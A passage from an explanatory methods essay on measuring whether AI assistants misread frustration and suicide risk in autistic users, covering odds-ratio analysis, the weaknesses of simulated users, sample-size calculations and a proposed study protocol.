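At each level k, a and b are the numbers of terse and non-terse turns in the group under study, c and d are the same numbers for the comparison group, and n is the total. An α of 1 means that equally frustrated people are equally likely to be terse in both groups. *Measurement invariance of the parent-reported Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire in autistic adolescents* uses a standard effect-size scale. Converted to odds ratios, values between about 0.65 and 1.5 are negligible, and values above 1.9 or below 0.53 are large.

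In the earlier example, typical users were terse in 40% of frustrated turns and 5% of others, while the habitually terse user was terse in 70% and 60%. If a whole group wrote like that user, the odds ratio for terseness between the group and typical users would be 3.5 in frustrated turns and 28.5 in the rest. Both ratios are large, and the difference between them means that terseness is much weaker evidence of frustration in this group. A single combined ratio would hide this difference, so testers should also calculate the ratio separately for each level of frustration.

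DIF analysis matches people across groups on a measure that must mean the same in both groups. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, needed such a measure to compare translated test questions, using about 100 language models as the test-takers. They couldn't assume that the models were equally able in every language, so they took the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, used these to put the languages on a common scale, and checked the remaining questions against it. They traced the instability in difficulty to particular questions rather than to whole languages.

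A test of assistants uses self-reports as its stable questions, but self-reports may not be stable. The suicide questionnaire described earlier, for example, didn't work the same way for autistic adults as for other adults.

For *Measurement Properties of the Suicidal Behaviour Questionnaire-Revised in Autistic Adults* (2020), Cassidy, Bradley and colleagues interviewed 15 autistic adults as they filled in the questionnaire, to find out how they understood its questions. They had prepared for these interviews with focus groups of autistic adults, clinicians and researchers, where one complaint was that the top answer for suicidal thoughts in the past year was only "5 or more times". Testers should also ask members of both groups what they understand by "How frustrated are you?", even though it looks simpler.

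### Can a model play the user?

The best argument for using a language model to simulate users is that recruiting people in a suicidal crisis for an experiment would be dangerous, and waiting for crises to occur would require an enormous sample. If 0.15% of users show explicit signs of such a crisis in a given week, as OpenAI estimated, a study would need about 133,000 users in each group to observe 200 cases in a week.

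*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind from the mental health company Spring Health. One model plays 100 invented users with different levels of suicide risk, and the assistant under test replies. Another model then judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions based on clinicians' advice, such as whether the assistant asked about suicidal thoughts when it should have.

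Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version, which had only 10 invented users. Six of the company's clinicians rated 90 conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Agreement among the clinicians was .77, and agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o, the judge, was .81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 53% of ratings, the clinicians faulted the assistant for not asking whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, but in only 1.5% did they fault it for failing to notice signs of risk.

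The judge therefore seems fairly reliable, at least by the standards of one company's clinicians. The simulated users were less convincing. Each had instructions to disclose a little, a moderate amount or a lot about their suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings of how much they disclosed matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time, when random guessing would match about a third of the time. Comparing the results for "low-disclosure" and "high-disclosure" users would therefore have shown little about whether assistants miss people who only hint.

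The clinicians also rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at an average of 2.89 out of 5. Bentley and colleagues have since made the simulation less repetitive, so newer versions may score higher.

Simulated users also tend to write in a style of their own. In early versions of VERA-MH, they wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the assistant profusely, until the developers gave the model playing them more detailed instructions. Users who write this way are unlikely to be mistaken for angry, so they are a poor test of whether an assistant misreads blunt users as angry.

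A simulated user can also represent some groups worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete shopping tasks, such as returning an order, with help from GPT-4o. The assistant completed 50.6% of the tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English.

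The researchers then compared these results with the assistant's success when a model played the customer. Averaged across levels of difficulty, the simulation was off by 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was off by 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, and by 18.9 for speakers of African American English and also for Indian participants. The study measured completed tasks, not misreading. It also compared every group with the same generic simulation, so it doesn't show whether a model told to write in a particular dialect would be a better substitute.

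Telling a model to play an autistic user creates a different problem. Sohyeon Park and colleagues, in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, had GPT-4o-mini play four students working on a group assignment. In each of 120 runs, the researchers added the word "autistic" to one student's traits, and the other students knew about it. The researchers questioned the characters after each conversation.

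Non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58% of conversations with an autistic partner and 43% of those with a non-autistic one. They said they treated autistic characters differently because of their autism 77% of the time. The autistic characters apparently hardly noticed, rating the difference in treatment at 2.2 out of 10 and how well they were treated at 9.2. In the explanations, autistic characters were described as easily overwhelmed, in need of extra help and grateful for it. Park and colleagues conclude that the model represents autistic people as socially dependent.

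Some of the questions invited such answers by asking about difficulties due to autism. The study also used one small model and was not designed to test how accurately it could imitate autistic people. But the study shows what could go wrong if a developer used a model like this to test an assistant.

Tests with simulated users can reward stereotyping. If the simulated autistic user feels overwhelmed, says so, and welcomes reassurance, an assistant that assumes all autistic people are overwhelmed will do very well, and one that waits for evidence may seem cold. The test may never include a calm autistic user who types "No. Do it again." If the same model plays both the user and the assistant, the test may mostly measure whether its assumptions about autistic people are the same in both roles.

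Belli and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may reinforce stereotypes. They left race out of the users' descriptions and did not give the users' names to the model that played them. They also warn that the simulated users mainly reflect people in the United States, and that machine translation would not capture how people hint at suicide in other languages.

Simulated users can still help testers rehearse a study, find obvious failures and explore situations that would be dangerous for real people. Before using simulated users to compare groups, testers should check that the assistant misreads them in the same ways it misreads real members of each group. They could run this check on frustration, which is much safer to study in real people than suicide risk.

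### How many people would it take?

Suppose an assistant misses frustration 10% of the time in one group and 20% in the other. The usual formula for the number of frustrated turns needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (.09 + .16) / .01 = 196

If there is no real difference, the 1.96 limits the chance of finding one to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, which is called its power. If users are frustrated in 15% of their turns, the study needs about 1,300 turns from each group to get 200 frustrated ones.

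This assumes that every turn is independent, but turns from one person resemble each other. The required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of frustrated turns per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's turns are, from 0 (no more alike than turns from different people) to 1 (identical). Suppose ρ is .2. If each person provides 20 turns, 3 of them frustrated, the factor is 1.4, and the study needs 280 frustrated turns from about 94 people. If each person provides 100 turns, 15 of them frustrated, the factor is 3.8. The study needs only 51 people, but they must provide about 5,100 turns in total instead of 1,900.

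Including more people with fewer turns each is usually better, especially if answering questions is tiring. *Masking, social context and perceived stress in autistic adults*, a study of 87 autistic people, followed the same principle by including anyone who had answered at least a quarter of the prompts.

### A protocol

To test whether an assistant misreads frustration more often in autistic users, a team could recruit about 100 autistic and 100 non-autistic people with similar ages, genders, first languages and experience with AI. A register is a convenient source of participants, but 87% of the masking study's participants, who were recruited through the Netherlands Autism Register, had been diagnosed as adults. The team should therefore also recruit through community organisations, including some for people who type with a device. Autistic adults helped create the app used in the masking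 study. In the new test, the team should pay autistic partners to help word the questions and decide which mistakes matter most.

Participants would use the assistant for their own purposes for two weeks. At about 28 random points, after they sent a message but before they saw the reply, a small window would prompt them to rate their frustration from 0 to 10, or choose "I can't tell", and to say what they wanted the assistant to do. With a response rate of 72%, this would give about 20 answers per person. The timing should be random because asking only after messages that look angry would leave out most of the cases where the assistant fails to notice frustration. The assistant should never see the answers.

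The team would later give the assistant a copy of each conversation up to that message and ask how likely it was that the user was frustrated. Asking during the live conversation could change the assistant's reply, as it sometimes did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

The team should score the assistant's live reply separately from its guess about the user's mental state. An assistant can guess correctly and still reply badly, as some models did in Kwon's study, and a wrong guess does little harm if it doesn't affect the reply. The score should cover whether the assistant apologised, offered comfort or changed its approach, and whether the user felt this was appropriate. The raters should include autistic people, and no rater should know which group a user belongs to.

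For each group, the team would then report the miss rate, the false alarm rate, calibration and how often people chose "I can't tell". It would also calculate odds ratios for cues such as short messages and missing pleasantries. To estimate uncertainty, it could repeatedly sample people at random from the data, keeping all of each person's turns together because they tend to be similar. Bentley and colleagues sampled whole conversations in much the same way.

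If the assistant misreads one group more than another, matched pairs of messages can help show whether writing style is the cause. The team could rewrite some of the participants' messages in the majority style and ask the writers to confirm that the meaning is unchanged. Because the writers have already said how they felt, the team can check both whether the assistant's guess changes and whether it becomes more accurate.

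The team should also report results for individuals, because a group average can look normal even when the assistant misreads some people very often. Suppose the false alarm rate is 5% for 90 of the autistic participants and 60% for the other 10. The group's average is 10.5%, so if the non-autistic average is 10%, the assistant will seem to treat both groups alike. With about 17 calm turns per person, one or two false alarms could easily be chance, but ten would be hard to explain by chance. The team could then ask the people with ten what the assistant keeps getting wrong.
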